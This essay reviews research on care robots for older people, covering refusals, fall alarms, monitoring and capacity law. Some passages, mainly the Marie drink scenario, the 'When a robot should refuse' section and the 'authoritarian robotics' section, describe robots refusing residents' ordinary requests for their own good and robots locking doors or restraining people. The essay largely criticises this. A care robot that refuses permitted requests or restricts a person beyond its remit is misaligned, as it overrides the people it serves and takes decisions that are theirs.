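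The relatives and professionals raised independence, the benefit that was supposed to justify withholding Marie's water. The older people, who were in Marie's position, did not mention it, but some of them did raise dehydration.

Bedaf and colleagues conclude that potential users would probably favour choice over long-term independence, which would make a robot that resists commands unacceptable. They are uneasy about this, and suggest that older people "at their most rational" probably know that they should do as much as they can for themselves. This appeals to Marie's settled preference, which the focus groups don't establish. On reflection, she may prefer a slow-healing leg to a daily fear of falling.

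Refusing also has a practical weakness. The professionals agreed that a robot must never harm its user, so it would eventually have to bring the water. Marie can simply wait if she knows this. Otherwise, the refusal relies on misleading her, and she gets thirstier the longer it continues.

### What Marie may have agreed to

Many participants assumed that Marie had agreed to have the robot, and some thought this bound her. One Dutch participant said that, having chosen the robot, "you also have to accept the things it does". Another compared ignoring the robot to seeing a doctor and not taking the medicine. Some relatives would have given the robot to somebody else if Marie didn't cooperate. Bedaf and colleagues call the older participants inconsistent, because they wanted the user to always be in control but also expected her to honour the agreement when the robot nagged.

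These views conflict less than they seem to. Marie may be wrong to break an agreement, but that doesn't mean a machine may enforce it by withholding water. The comparison with the doctor supports Marie, since a patient who asks for advice can still ignore it.

What Marie agreed to also matters, and the story mentions no agreement. Accepting a robot into her house does not mean accepting that it will leave her thirsty if she won't walk. The case would be harder if she had told the robot on Monday not to fetch her any drinks before noon, however much she asked. If she then asked for one on Tuesday morning, the robot would have to choose between two of her instructions, and she might have a good reason for the second, such as a more painful leg.

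The study records people's reasons well but is a poor guide to how common each view is. Participants volunteered, some groups had a dominant speaker, and none of the participants had gone without a drink because of a robot.

### Judging a nurse who accepts a refusal

Larger experiments have asked people to judge what a robot should do when a patient refuses medicine. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) began *Moral psychology of nursing robots* by interviewing 30 care-home residents in Finland, aged 69 to 97. Each heard a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force. The most common reactions were aversion and fear, and many residents were so concerned with the patient's loss of control that they forgot about the robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing, but many said a human could at least explain her reasons.

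Four experiments then varied the story. A doctor orders a nurse, either human or robot, to make sure a patient in involuntary treatment takes a medicine, although the nurse has information that it is not absolutely necessary. The nurse either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor. Participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten statements, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 7.

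The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared (ηp²), roughly the share of the variation in scores that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| What else varied | Participants | Forcing or accepting the refusal (ηp²) | How far the robot scored below the human when forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
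| Nothing | 135 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| The nurse's competence | 981 | 0.03 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Whether the patient later died | 267 | 0.10 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| A human or an AI doctor | 500 | 0.17 | About 0.7 |

The paper reports a total of 2,150 participants, but these samples add up to 1,883. It also reports the last gap as 1.44, but the test statistic beside that figure suggests that it is the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of doctor, so the average gap is probably about half as large.

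On average, participants preferred the nurse who accepted the refusal, and they judged forcing medication more harshly when a robot did it. A robot that accepted the refusal usually scored about as well as a human. When the story described a human nurse as incompetent, however, participants preferred her to follow the doctor's order, by 0.35 points. A further experiment with 403 people, recruited through Finnish student unions, found no significant overall preference for accepting the refusal.

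Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of personal autonomy. That is a fair reading, but the robot in their story disobeys a doctor to do what the patient wants, so the result does not support a robot that disobeys the patient.

A later online experiment, with 524 participants mostly from Brazil and Portugal, removed force from the story. A woman with no cognitive problems who receives care at home refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. The nurse, human or robot, describes either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. The nurse then either respects her decision or tells her that she will have to take the medicine. Each participant read one of the eight versions produced by combining these three differences.

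| Rating of the nurse, from 1 to 7 | Accepts the refusal | Insists | ηp² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Accepting the refusal therefore made the nurse seem more acceptable and much warmer, but slightly less competent and trustworthy. Those small drops could still influence design, because a manufacturer that wants its robot to look competent has a reason to make it insist.

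Participants rated the robot's conduct about as acceptable as the human's (ηp² = 0.002), but held the human more responsible (4.44 against 3.30). The absence of force may explain why the acceptability result differs from the Finnish results, although the patient and the setting also changed. Stressing benefits rather than harm made no overall difference to any rating, though among nurses who stressed benefits, participants found the one who insisted more trustworthy (5.54 against 5.01).

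Vignettes like these measure what onlookers think of a refusal that doesn't affect them. Participants in the second experiment were 39 on average, and only 11.5 percent had ever needed care themselves. Readers of the Finnish story also know that the medicine isn't essential, which a real robot would have to establish. Both stories end before the patient responds, so they can't show whether framing would have changed her mind, or how she would feel about the robot after its fifth attempt.

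### When a robot should refuse

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that a machine that always does what people ask is of limited use and possibly unsafe. In one of their examples, a blind woman tells her robot guide dog to go because the light is green, but a driver is about to run the red light. In another, a patient asks a nurse robot for water while someone nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. Refusing is clearly right in both cases. The patient has to wait for his water because someone else needs the robot more, not because waiting is good for him.

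They say the robot has to justify a refusal, including why it could not have decided otherwise, and that the user should be able to override it in many cases. She may override it if the risk is only to herself or if the robot objects on ethical or legal grounds, but not if the task is impossible or would endanger other people. If the robot refuses for efficiency or to avoid damage to itself, she may override it only in an emergency.

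These conditions are also a reply to anyone who thinks the robot should refuse to bring Marie drinks. She could override the refusal because it is for her own health. The robot would tell her that walking helps her leg heal but would bring the water if she still wanted it, so the refusal would amount to a reminder with a reason.

The guide dog seems to contradict this, since the danger is to its owner. Slavkovik and colleagues first say that a user should have no choice when obeying her would cause serious harm to her or someone else, and only later allow her to override risks to herself. Each woman's knowledge can explain the difference. The blind woman wants to cross the road safely and doesn't know about the car, so stopping her serves the purpose of her command. Marie knows that her leg needs exercise, because the robot suggests a walk several times a day.

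*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) goes further and describes agents that learn when to override commands for the sake of people's long-term well-being. Such a robot might well refuse Marie. But the dispute is about her long-term well-being, and a robot has less information than her nurse, who can see her wince and adjust what they do. A professional carer who encourages a client to make her own tea can always give in and make it for her.

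A refusal is easier to accept if it comes with an alternative. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robot refusals, includes a scenario in which a supervisor tells a robot to lift an overloaded crate. The robot can lift the crate anyway, express its concern and refuse, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. A care robot that can't safely carry a full teapot could offer a flask, and the resident would still get her tea. Offering Marie a walk to the kitchen when she asks for a bottle of water is different, because it replaces what she asked for with something she has been avoiding.

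Overriding a refusal can also have consequences for the user. Slavkovik and colleagues want the user to accept liability when she overrides the robot. That may be reasonable for a taxi passenger who demands an illegal turn, but a 78-year-old woman who is told that she will be responsible for whatever happens to her leg may go without a drink she wants.

The paper does not discuss users whose decision-making capacity is in doubt, for whom relatives and professionals in the focus groups made an exception. If a resident can't understand that a drink is hot enough to scald her, her insistence is a poor reason to hand it over. She still needs to drink, though, so the robot could bring her something cooler.

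## Monitoring, alarms and locked doors

A resident can argue with a robot that refuses her a drink, but a monitoring system may respond to her movements before she has said anything. Its sensors record a movement, its software classifies it as safe or dangerous, and the system might then speak a warning, message a nurse, switch off the cooker or lock a door. A robot with strong enough arms could physically restrain her.

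The events a system treats as dangerous matter as much as how it responds. The Nobi lamp, a ceiling light with sensors, mainly detects falls. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* describes how the lamp asks a fallen resident whether she is okay and, if she calls for help or doesn't answer, sends staff a message and an image. It doesn't stop her from doing anything. A bed or chair alarm, by contrast, treats getting up as the danger and goes off when a pressure pad registers the movement.

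### Why most alarms are false

Even frail people get up safely nearly every time. *Robots in Nursing Homes*, a paper on fall prevention, gives an average of 1.7 falls per nursing-home resident per year, or 85 a year in a home with 50 residents. If each resident gets up 20 times a day, that makes 365,000 times a year across the home. Assuming for simplicity that every fall happens on getting up, about one attempt in 4,300 ends in a fall.

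In this home, an alarm that recognises 95 percent of the dangerous attempts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones would produce 81 true alarms and more than 18,000 false ones a year, or about 50 alarms a day.

| Safe attempts wrongly flagged | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81 | 18,246 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 81 | 3,649 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 365 | 18% |

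Catching every dangerous attempt would add only four true alarms a year. Nearly all the improvement has to come from flagging fewer safe ones.

Laboratory tests can hide the problem of false alarms. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review, lists a wearable prototype that was 100 percent accurate on 105 acted movements, 35 of which were falls. With so many falls in the test, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 70 safe movements would raise only three or four false alarms.

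Real falls are harder to detect. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, monitored seven residents of a Japanese facility for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. A ceiling camera measured distances, and its software tracked 18 points on the body. Two researchers watched all the recordings and counted 74 falls. The system had detected 39 of these, and staff had reported only 21. Forty-five percent of the system's alerts were for real falls. After an update, the system detected 23 of 34 falls, but the share of real alerts was no higher.

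The 45 percent figure looks far better than those in the table, but these residents fell about 60 times as often as the average nursing-home resident. The published figures imply about 47 false alerts in 6,272 hours, or 66 per resident per year. At that rate, a resident who falls 1.7 times a year would get 66 false alerts for about one real one. The true number of false alerts for such a resident may be lower, because the software could be unusually likely to mistake the movements of people with Parkinson's disease for falls.

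### How alarms keep people in their chairs

Staff can ignore any of these alarms. Ronald Shorr, who led a large trial of bed alarms, told HFM Magazine that nurses often ignored them because so many were false (*Bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls*). He added that a patient may already have fallen by the time the alarm sounds. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 52 percent of alarms were false and staff who were not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond.

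A nurse who responds to an alarm can either walk with the resident or ask her to sit down. If a walk takes ten minutes and sitting her down takes one, responding to 50 alarms a day would take more than eight hours with walks or 50 minutes without them. A short-staffed home will tend to sit residents down, even if nobody there wants to confine them. The resident may then stop trying to get up, because each attempt brings a noise and a nurse who tells her to sit.

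The evidence for this effect is thin. Pu and colleagues cite work on harm to patients' mobility and personal autonomy, but *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (Considine, Berry and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research in which alarms changed neither patients' fear of falling nor their ability to function. Hospital stays are usually short, so such research could easily miss the loss of strength that occurs when a care-home resident spends months in a chair.

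Pu and colleagues' ward audits also found that only about two thirds of patients had a call bell within reach. A patient with an alarm under her and no bell within reach can summon a nurse only by starting to get up, which the alarm is meant to discourage.

### Whether bed alarms prevent falls

Some loss of freedom might be worth it if alarms prevented many injuries. Shorr and colleagues tested whether they do in a trial published in 2012, with 27,672 patients in 16 nursing units of an American hospital. They randomly assigned half the units to receive training and technical support for using bed alarms. The other units had alarms available but got no encouragement to use them.

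The units encouraged to use alarms used them 36 times as much as the other units, but did not have significantly fewer falls or injuries. The ratio comparing the change in fall rates was 1.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), slightly in favour of the units with few alarms. Even the encouraged units used alarms on only about 6 percent of patient-days, so the trial is better evidence about a policy of promoting alarms than about an alarm's effect on a particular patient.

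Later trials support the same conclusion. Haines, Stephen and colleagues (2026) combined 11 randomised hospital trials in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls*. They found that the fall rate was 7 percent lower with alarms, with a confidence interval from 17 percent lower to 4 percent higher. They calculate that this would mean about two fewer falls a year on a full 30-bed ward. The rate of falls with injury was the same with and without alarms.

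Studies without randomisation looked more favourable to alarms, possibly because some researchers stopped collecting data after a run of good results, as Haines and colleagues suggest. In studies whose plans were not registered in advance, the last months of data with alarms were unusually good. Registered trials showed no such trend, so early stopping is a more likely explanation than alarms becoming more effective. The only study of a dementia ward had a favourable result but was not randomised, so whether alarms help there remains open.

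In a trial by Pu and colleagues, eighteen wards in Melbourne either reduced their use of alarms or tried to eliminate it. Hospital representatives had agreed beforehand to tolerate up to two extra falls per 1,000 bed-days. On wards that reduced alarms, the best estimate was 0.22 extra falls, and the upper confidence limit was just below two. On wards that tried to eliminate them, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Patients on these wards reported less sleep disturbance from alarms.

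Care homes differ from hospitals because residents stay for years and staff know them better. But *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a review of studies in long-term care facilities, is not much more encouraging. The most common problem was that alarms did not work as the only measure, followed by staff becoming desensitized to them. None of this research tested a locked door or a robot that holds people back, so it can't show whether stronger restrictions would work better. It does undermine the assumption that a restriction must make people safer because it is meant to.

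### AI fall detection in care homes

Reported benefits are larger for newer systems. Lancaster University's *Independent Evaluation of the Nobi lamp pilot in Lancashire and South Cumbria* covers about 800 lamps in 80 homes. Falls dropped from 1.85 per resident per month in the lamps' "learning mode" to 1.27 in "active mode", a reduction of about 32 percent in the evaluators' model. Ambulance call-outs fell by 23 percent. Staff reached fallen residents in 3 minutes on average, down from 11.

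The evaluators compared residents with themselves over time, which controls for lasting differences between people. However, the scheme gave priority to high-risk homes and put the lamps in the bedrooms of residents likely to fall. People chosen after a period of frequent falls often fall less later, even without a lamp. The shorter response time is easier to believe, because staff can't respond quickly to a fall they don't know about.

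Bournemouth One's *Bournemouth care homes see falls drop* reports an even larger reduction, 49.2 percent, from a simple before-and-after comparison in six homes that used sound and motion sensors at night. A broader review, *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, concludes that the evidence does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. In a hospital comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, patients with AI monitoring had 17 falls, six of which caused significant injuries, and patients without it had 20, four of which did. These numbers are too small to show whether the monitoring helped or harmed patients.

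The most credible benefit of these systems is faster help after a fall, which doesn't require restricting residents. The Nobi lamp also lights up when a resident gets out of bed, which makes the walk to the toilet safer instead of discouraging it.

### What a report to the family or nurse changes

A robot that reports on a resident can restrict her even when nobody stops her from doing anything. In *Care, monitoring, and companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) analysed the same 21 focus groups that discussed Marie's drinks. If the robot reveals that Marie has misled her nurse about how much she moves, Marie loses a way of declining exercise without an argument. She then has to walk, argue or get rid of the robot.

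Older people in the groups were the most willing to let a robot pass on health information. One saw no point in having the robot otherwise. Jenkins and Draper find this surprising, since these participants would be the ones under observation. But other participants called such monitoring "unethical" or "Big Brother-ish".

Another story is about Louis, who is 75 and falls regularly. He usually gets up by himself and doesn't let the robot tell his family. After one fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to give him extra care. The family now wants the robot to alert them whenever he falls.

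Some participants thought the family's work gave them a say, and one described it as "a bit of a quid pro quo". A Dutch professional suggested the children could tell Louis that they could not care for him if he refused. That would put a lot of pressure on a man who depends on them for meals and laundry. Several participants wanted his sons to deal with such matters instead of his daughters-in-law, even though the women did much of the caring.

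Reporting everything could backfire. A professional in France warned that parents may use no device at all when their children force things on them. If Louis unplugged the robot, it could not report even a serious fall to his family. Carers might also change their behaviour. One professional feared that someone could program the robot "to turn against me", and Jenkins and Draper worry that relatives who feel replaced by a robot may withdraw.

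A less intrusive rule would suit Louis better. His family needs to know about the falls he can't recover from, so the robot could ask whether he is all right and alert them only if he asks for help, doesn't answer or is still on the floor after a few minutes. Technology for this exists. *Feasibility of Ambient Sensing Technology for Fall Detection* (Ferguson, Gholizadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a home-care system in which an alert centre uses the location and duration of a fall to help decide what to do.

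One professional suggested that Marie and the nurse look at a print-out together, which would be less invasive than having the robot announce that she had ignored it three times. Jenkins and Draper add that residents could decide in advance what happens to their information and revisit the decision periodically. They still put safety ahead of companionship and accept some limits on autonomy now to protect it later. That argument applies to the fall that led to Louis's infection, but not to the many falls he handles himself. Because the groups discussed invented characters, nobody observed whether people actually hide things from a robot that reports on them or stop using it.

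### The slope towards "authoritarian robotics"

Sharkey and Sharkey worry that monitoring will lead to physical control. In *Granny and the robots*, they describe a robot that recognises a cooker left on or a bath about to overflow and warns the person. It could also turn the cooker off. It would then be a short step to gently restraining the person when she climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard, and they fear that this could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

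Sensors that detect a resident leaving could also lock the front door or call staff, and a future robot might follow her outside and guide her home. Sharkey and Sharkey compare the possible result to imprisonment without trial. They accept that it seems right for a robot to stop someone from walking into heavy traffic, but doubt that it can be trusted to recognise danger. As an extreme case, they imagine a robot taking high-calorie food away from a woman to prevent obesity.

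The argument could mean that there is no principled place to stop, or that people won't stop in practice. A principled limit seems possible, such as a rule that the robot may act on appliances but never on the resident's body. An inspector could easily check this, but the rule would permit the locked door and the confiscated food, since neither involves touching her. Sharkey and Sharkey's own suggestion, that a robot must ask permission before it physically interacts with or moves someone, would also permit both.

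A better test is whether the resident can undo the robot's action herself, at once and without anyone's permission. This test allows the robot to turn off a cooker, which she can turn back on, but not to lock a door, take away food or grip her, however gently it does so.

This limit is hardest to defend in traffic, because it would forbid the robot to hold her back from an oncoming car. A designer could add an exception for immediate, deadly danger that she hasn't noticed, as with the guide dog that disobeys its blind owner. But she may walk up to a kerb thousands of times without ever stepping in front of a car. Even if the robot were fairly accurate, most of its grabs would come when she was about to stop anyway, and they might pull her off balance. The exception would have to be very narrow, and the robot would have to let go as soon as the car had passed.

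People may not respect such a limit. In a home with a door sensor and an electronic lock, moving from an alert to a locked door may take only a change of settings. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In Shorr and colleagues' trial, a large increase in alarm use did not change the number of patients whom staff physically restrained. In the Lancashire pilot, staff checked some residents more often after the lamps recorded them leaving their beds, but reduced one-to-one supervision for others. So monitoring increased control over some residents and reduced it over others, rather than steadily increasing it as Sharkey and Sharkey feared.

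Some systems are already limited to alerting staff. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, a Swedish study plan, describes ceiling sensors that send an alert when a patient tries to get up but never start a clinical action themselves. Staff decide whether and how to respond. The software therefore can't lock anyone in, but a nurse can still tell the patient to sit down, so a home needs a rule for its staff as well as its machines. Whether a locked door legally counts as restraint is a separate question.

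### A smart home with an override

Orpwood and colleagues' smart home for a man with dementia came close to meeting the test of whether he could undo its actions. The team first kept detailed records of his behaviour and consulted his daughter and care workers. The system automatically cut off the cooker and turned off taps he had left on for some time, but he could override both. When he got out of bed at night, the toilet light came on and a voice suggested that he go there. At the apartment door, a recording of his daughter's voice encouraged him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted staff but did not stop him.

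Orpwood calls this approach "carer emulation" in *The design and evaluation of new technologies to support people with dementia*. The house followed the same order as a carer, who first prompts the person to deal with a problem and steps in only if there is no response.

The man could override the timer with only limited added risk, even though he tended to forget that the cooker was on, because the timer could switch it off again. The system's mistakes also did him little harm. If it turned off the heat under a pan he was watching, he had to turn a knob, and if it misread a walk to the window as an attempt to leave, he heard a message he didn't need. If the system had locked the door instead of playing a message, a similar misreading could have kept him inside.

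Sharkey and Sharkey report that one man's continence and sleep improved in a home that a team had adapted to his habits. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, and a standard product might not work as well.

A member of the project told Scientific American, in *"Smart" devices may help dementia sufferers remember to shut off stove*, that people accepted a recorded voice as long as they could see where it came from, and recommended recordings of relatives or friends. Connaught Court, a care home in York, is now trying a bedside device that lights up when a resident wakes at night and plays a message from a loved one or carer, according to RMBI's *Connaught Court among first in the UK to try cutting edge technology* (2026). A familiar voice is less frightening than a stranger's, but a man with dementia who hears his daughter at night may get up to look for her.

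## Whose instructions the robot follows

Several people can tell a care robot what to do, most of them before the resident gives any instructions. The manufacturer chooses the default settings, the care home switches functions on or off, a nurse enters the medicine times and a daughter decides who gets the alerts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, point out that older people are usually meant to benefit from these systems but are not always the main users of the interface. In private homes, families often set the device up and deal with its faults. In care homes, many functions reach the resident only through staff.

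| Who | How they instruct the robot | What they may want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Speaks to it or touches a screen | Help on her own terms |
| Relatives | Set it up and choose who gets alerts | Reassurance and little maintenance |
| Staff | Enter tasks and times, answer alerts | Few, clear alerts and less work |
| Operator, such as a care home | Decides which functions are on | Reliability and compliance with regulations |
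| Manufacturer | Sets the defaults and sends updates | Easy support and little blame |

Suppose a manager sets the robot at the garden door to keep the door shut after six in the evening. When a resident asks to go out at seven, opening the door is no longer among the robot's options, so it doesn't weigh her request against the manager's. The manager's instruction has overridden her wishes without her knowledge. The robot's records would show only that the door stayed shut on schedule, with no sign of the conflict.

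### Focus groups on six values

In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2017) examined such conflicts using the same 21 focus groups that discussed Marie's drinks and Louis's falls. Their results are therefore a fuller account of those sessions, not separate evidence, although they count 123 participants and Bedaf and colleagues count 122.

Draper and Sorell had proposed six values for care robots on philosophical grounds: personal autonomy, independence, enablement (helping people regain abilities), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They had argued that personal autonomy should override the other five. They then wrote scenarios in which the values clash, to find out whether older people and carers agreed.

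Two of the scenarios concern what other people may program the robot to do. Frank, 89, talks with an old friend about fishing once a month or so, and his daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum. Nina, 70, has been short-tempered since a stroke. Her robot withholds help until she says please and thank you, and she insists that somebody reprogram it.

Participants in all three groups looked for a compromise first. When they couldn't find one, the older participants and the relatives mostly deferred to the older person's wishes, as they did over Marie's drinks. The professionals were less willing to concede, partly because they had to divide their time fairly among clients. One professional would have made Louis's support at home depend on his accepting the fall alert. If he agreed under that condition, the robot's settings would record his consent.

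Draper, Sorell and colleagues report the older participants' answers in more detail in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*. One thought Nina "ought to be involved in the programming", and a Dutch participant would not have let Frank's daughter program the robot against his wishes. But many accepted some pressure on Frank. A participant in France suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that he would come across the forum by accident. Frank might well enjoy the forum, but the trick works only if he doesn't realise who controls his robot.

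Participants also argued from the robot's role. They said that if it is a servant, it should do as Frank or Nina says, but if it is more like a nurse, it shouldn't help Louis gamble online, because a nurse wouldn't suggest a game of poker. This argument is of limited help because the same people gave the robot different roles in different scenarios, so they may have chosen the role to fit the answer they already favoured.

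When discussing Louis's gambling, participants thought relatives' interests counted if they concerned the care they provided, but not if they concerned an inheritance. By that standard, his daughters-in-law have a say about falls that leave them nursing him for days, but not about poker losses he can afford.

Safety was the main exception to putting the older person first. The predominant view in every group, including older people, was that the robot should summon help after a serious fall, whatever the older person wanted. Louis could choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how soon, but he couldn't turn the alert off completely.

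Draper and Sorell acknowledge that building the scenarios around their six values almost certainly biased the results. It is therefore unsurprising that no new values emerged. The finding that personal autonomy takes priority is better supported, because participants were free to side with the daughter or the nurse and usually didn't.

### A robot that takes residents to therapy

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed 23 people about a robot that a Swiss nursing home was considering: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The robot would find a resident, remind her of a therapy session and guide her there. For each of the robot's tasks, interviewees chose the three most important of 14 values printed on cards and explained why.

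Every group accepted that a resident may refuse therapy, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. "It should motivate but not decide," said one relative. A therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and doubted that a robot could tell when it was worth saying two more sentences.

Therapists also wanted the robot to notify them when a resident refused, so that they could intervene. This can be good care if she refused because her knee hurt and the therapist can help with it. But if she simply wanted to stay in bed, she may have to justify her decision again to the therapist.

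The groups disagreed about whether the robot should accompany residents back to their rooms. Some residents would rather return alone, and one of them didn't want to burden the robot too much. A caregiver objected that some residents can't judge the danger and that staff may not be able to find them afterwards. In such cases, the caregiver said, "safety comes first". Staff are also concerned for the other residents, because searching for a missing resident takes staff away from them.

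Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept her decision and then tell staff. A caregiver could still stop her in the corridor.

The interviewees meant different things by "respect". Residents connected it with making their own decisions. Two of the three relatives thought residents might not follow the robot unless it politely showed "some authority", as one put it. A designer asked to make the robot respectful could therefore build one that leaves decisions to residents or one that politely exerts authority over them.

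Personal autonomy came up much less often than competence, trust or safety. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest this is because autonomy mattered mainly when a resident refused, whereas she could fall at any point on the way. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rank values by how often people mention them. The study included five residents from one home and a robot that wasn't yet in service, so it is better evidence of where people disagree than of how many are on each side.

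### Filming in the bathroom

In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) show how one group's opinion can determine a robot's settings. They presented two dilemmas to 25 medical staff and 22 care workers, but to no older people. In one, Mr A has nearly fallen twice and leaves the bathroom door open so that the robot can watch him, but he doesn't want it to watch while he undresses. In the other, Mr K ignores the robot's instructions to take a medicine because the medicine makes him excessively sleepy.

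| Statement, rated from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) | Care workers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| The robot should stop filming at once when asked | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Older people or their guardians may change the filming settings | 4.86 | 5.08 |
| Detecting falls matters more than dignity or privacy | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| The robot should stop prompting at once if he refuses medicine | 3.09 | 3.20 |

The groups differed significantly on stopping the filming and on falls, but not on the other two statements. The care workers' average for stopping the filming was 3.82, close to the midpoint of 4 on the seven-point scale, and their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so as a group they were more divided than opposed. The 2.3 is the square root of the figure in the paper, because the figures it labels as standard deviations fit its test results only if they are variances.

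The team nevertheless based its robot's ethical settings on the care workers' judgements, because the robot would take over part of their job. The robot, called Dori, is a teddy bear on wheels. If a user says "Turn off the camera", Dori first explains why the camera is necessary and turns it off only if he says no again. When Dori is carrying out a task for a caregiver, it may ask up to three times. If the user refuses three prompts about medicine, Dori stops asking and sends a record to his family and medical staff.

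A robot based on the medical staff's answers would presumably have turned off the camera at the first request. Mr A has to ask twice because the designers based the robot on one group's average answers rather than another's, and he has no way of finding that out.

Dori intrudes less than an ordinary camera would. It can reduce the image to the positions of the body's joints and record only events such as falls, without storing pictures. This prevents anyone from looking at pictures of Mr A later, but he asked the robot not to watch him.

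Kim and colleagues also give both older users and their families control over the settings, but assume that users and families have the same goals and leave shared decision-making out of the study. The paper therefore has no rule for what the robot should do if Mr A switches the monitoring off and his daughter switches it back on.

### How far the resident's decision comes first

Draper and Sorell's participants and Zhong and Schmiedel's interviewees broadly agreed that the resident's decision should usually prevail. Even the workers in Kim and colleagues' study tended to accept that the robot should give up after about three attempts. People in the studies also made similar exceptions for serious danger and for residents who can no longer judge the danger for themselves.

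In a care home, however, those exceptions could cover most of the day, because many residents have dementia and nearly every walk carries some risk of a fall. What the robot does can therefore depend more on who decides that an exception applies than on the general rule. Some caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) thought that responsibility for decisions affecting patients' health should always rest with caregivers. If that includes decisions about walking, eating and drinking, residents would make few decisions for themselves.

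None of these studies offers much evidence about people with advanced dementia. The robot in the focus groups was for people without significant cognitive impairment, and the Swiss residents were well enough to give interviews. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, still lists as open questions who should make decisions when a person is cognitively impaired and whether a robot may act without that person's consent to protect them.

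### Capacity for one decision at a time

England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to assume that a person has decision-making capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They must first take all practicable steps to help her decide, and they may not conclude that she lacks capacity merely because her decision is unwise. If she lacks it, they must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive action would achieve the same purpose.

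Professionals assess capacity for a specific decision at a particular time, as Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* guidance explains. The legal test also requires the person to remember the relevant information long enough to use it.

The woman at the garden door may get the year wrong and still understand that the path is wet and that she fell last month. If she understands this and says she would rather take the risk than sit indoors, she can make this decision, even if every nurse thinks it foolish. If she looks at the puddles and insists that the path is dry and that she has never fallen, she may be unable to make this decision today, but she may still be able to choose her lunch.

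A robot that gives less weight to a person's instructions on every subject because her care record describes her as "confused" therefore gets both capacity and the statistics wrong. Some methods of preference inference have a subtler flaw. They estimate how rational a person is from how closely her choices match what the model rates as good for her, so each unwise choice makes the robot less likely to follow the next one. The Act forbids people from using roughly the same reasoning.

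A robot shouldn't assess capacity by itself, since it would have to judge whether she is weighing the information or only repeating it. It could still help with the practicable steps, such as showing her a picture of the path, repeating the question slowly, or waiting until the morning, when she thinks more clearly.

### Helping someone decide and deciding for her

In substitute decision-making, someone else decides for the resident, based on her best interests or on what she would probably have chosen. In supported decision-making, she decides herself, and others help her understand the options and express what she wants. The Mental Capacity Act allows both, but a substitute decides only if support fails.

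Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further towards supported decision-making. It recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to support in using it. Safeguards must ensure respect for the person's "rights, will and preferences". The article doesn't mention best interests. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace all substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. If nobody can establish what a person wants despite significant efforts, the committee would have decisions follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

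Critics reply that when a resident can't communicate, someone still has to choose how to interpret the resident's will and preferences, which may amount to substitute decision-making. The two can also conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler reads "will" as a person's deeply held values and "preferences" as what she wants at the moment, which is close to the distinction between a settled preference and a passing one. The convention doesn't specify which should take priority.

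Suppose a resident stands at the door with her coat on and says she needs to go home. Her daughter might make a substitute decision by setting the robot to keep the door shut. To support the resident's own decision, the robot could instead tell her that it is nine o'clock and raining, ask what she needs to do at home and offer to ring her daughter, though she might still want to go.

Support has to address her actual reason for not wanting to go out. Draper and Sorell give the example of someone who is afraid of tripping in the park, where offering to walk with her and lend an arm solves the problem. If she doesn't want to go because she dislikes walking in the rain, offering to join her doesn't help. A robot can also steer her decision while appearing to support her, for example by listing every danger of a walk and none of its pleasures.

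### Earlier wishes against present ones

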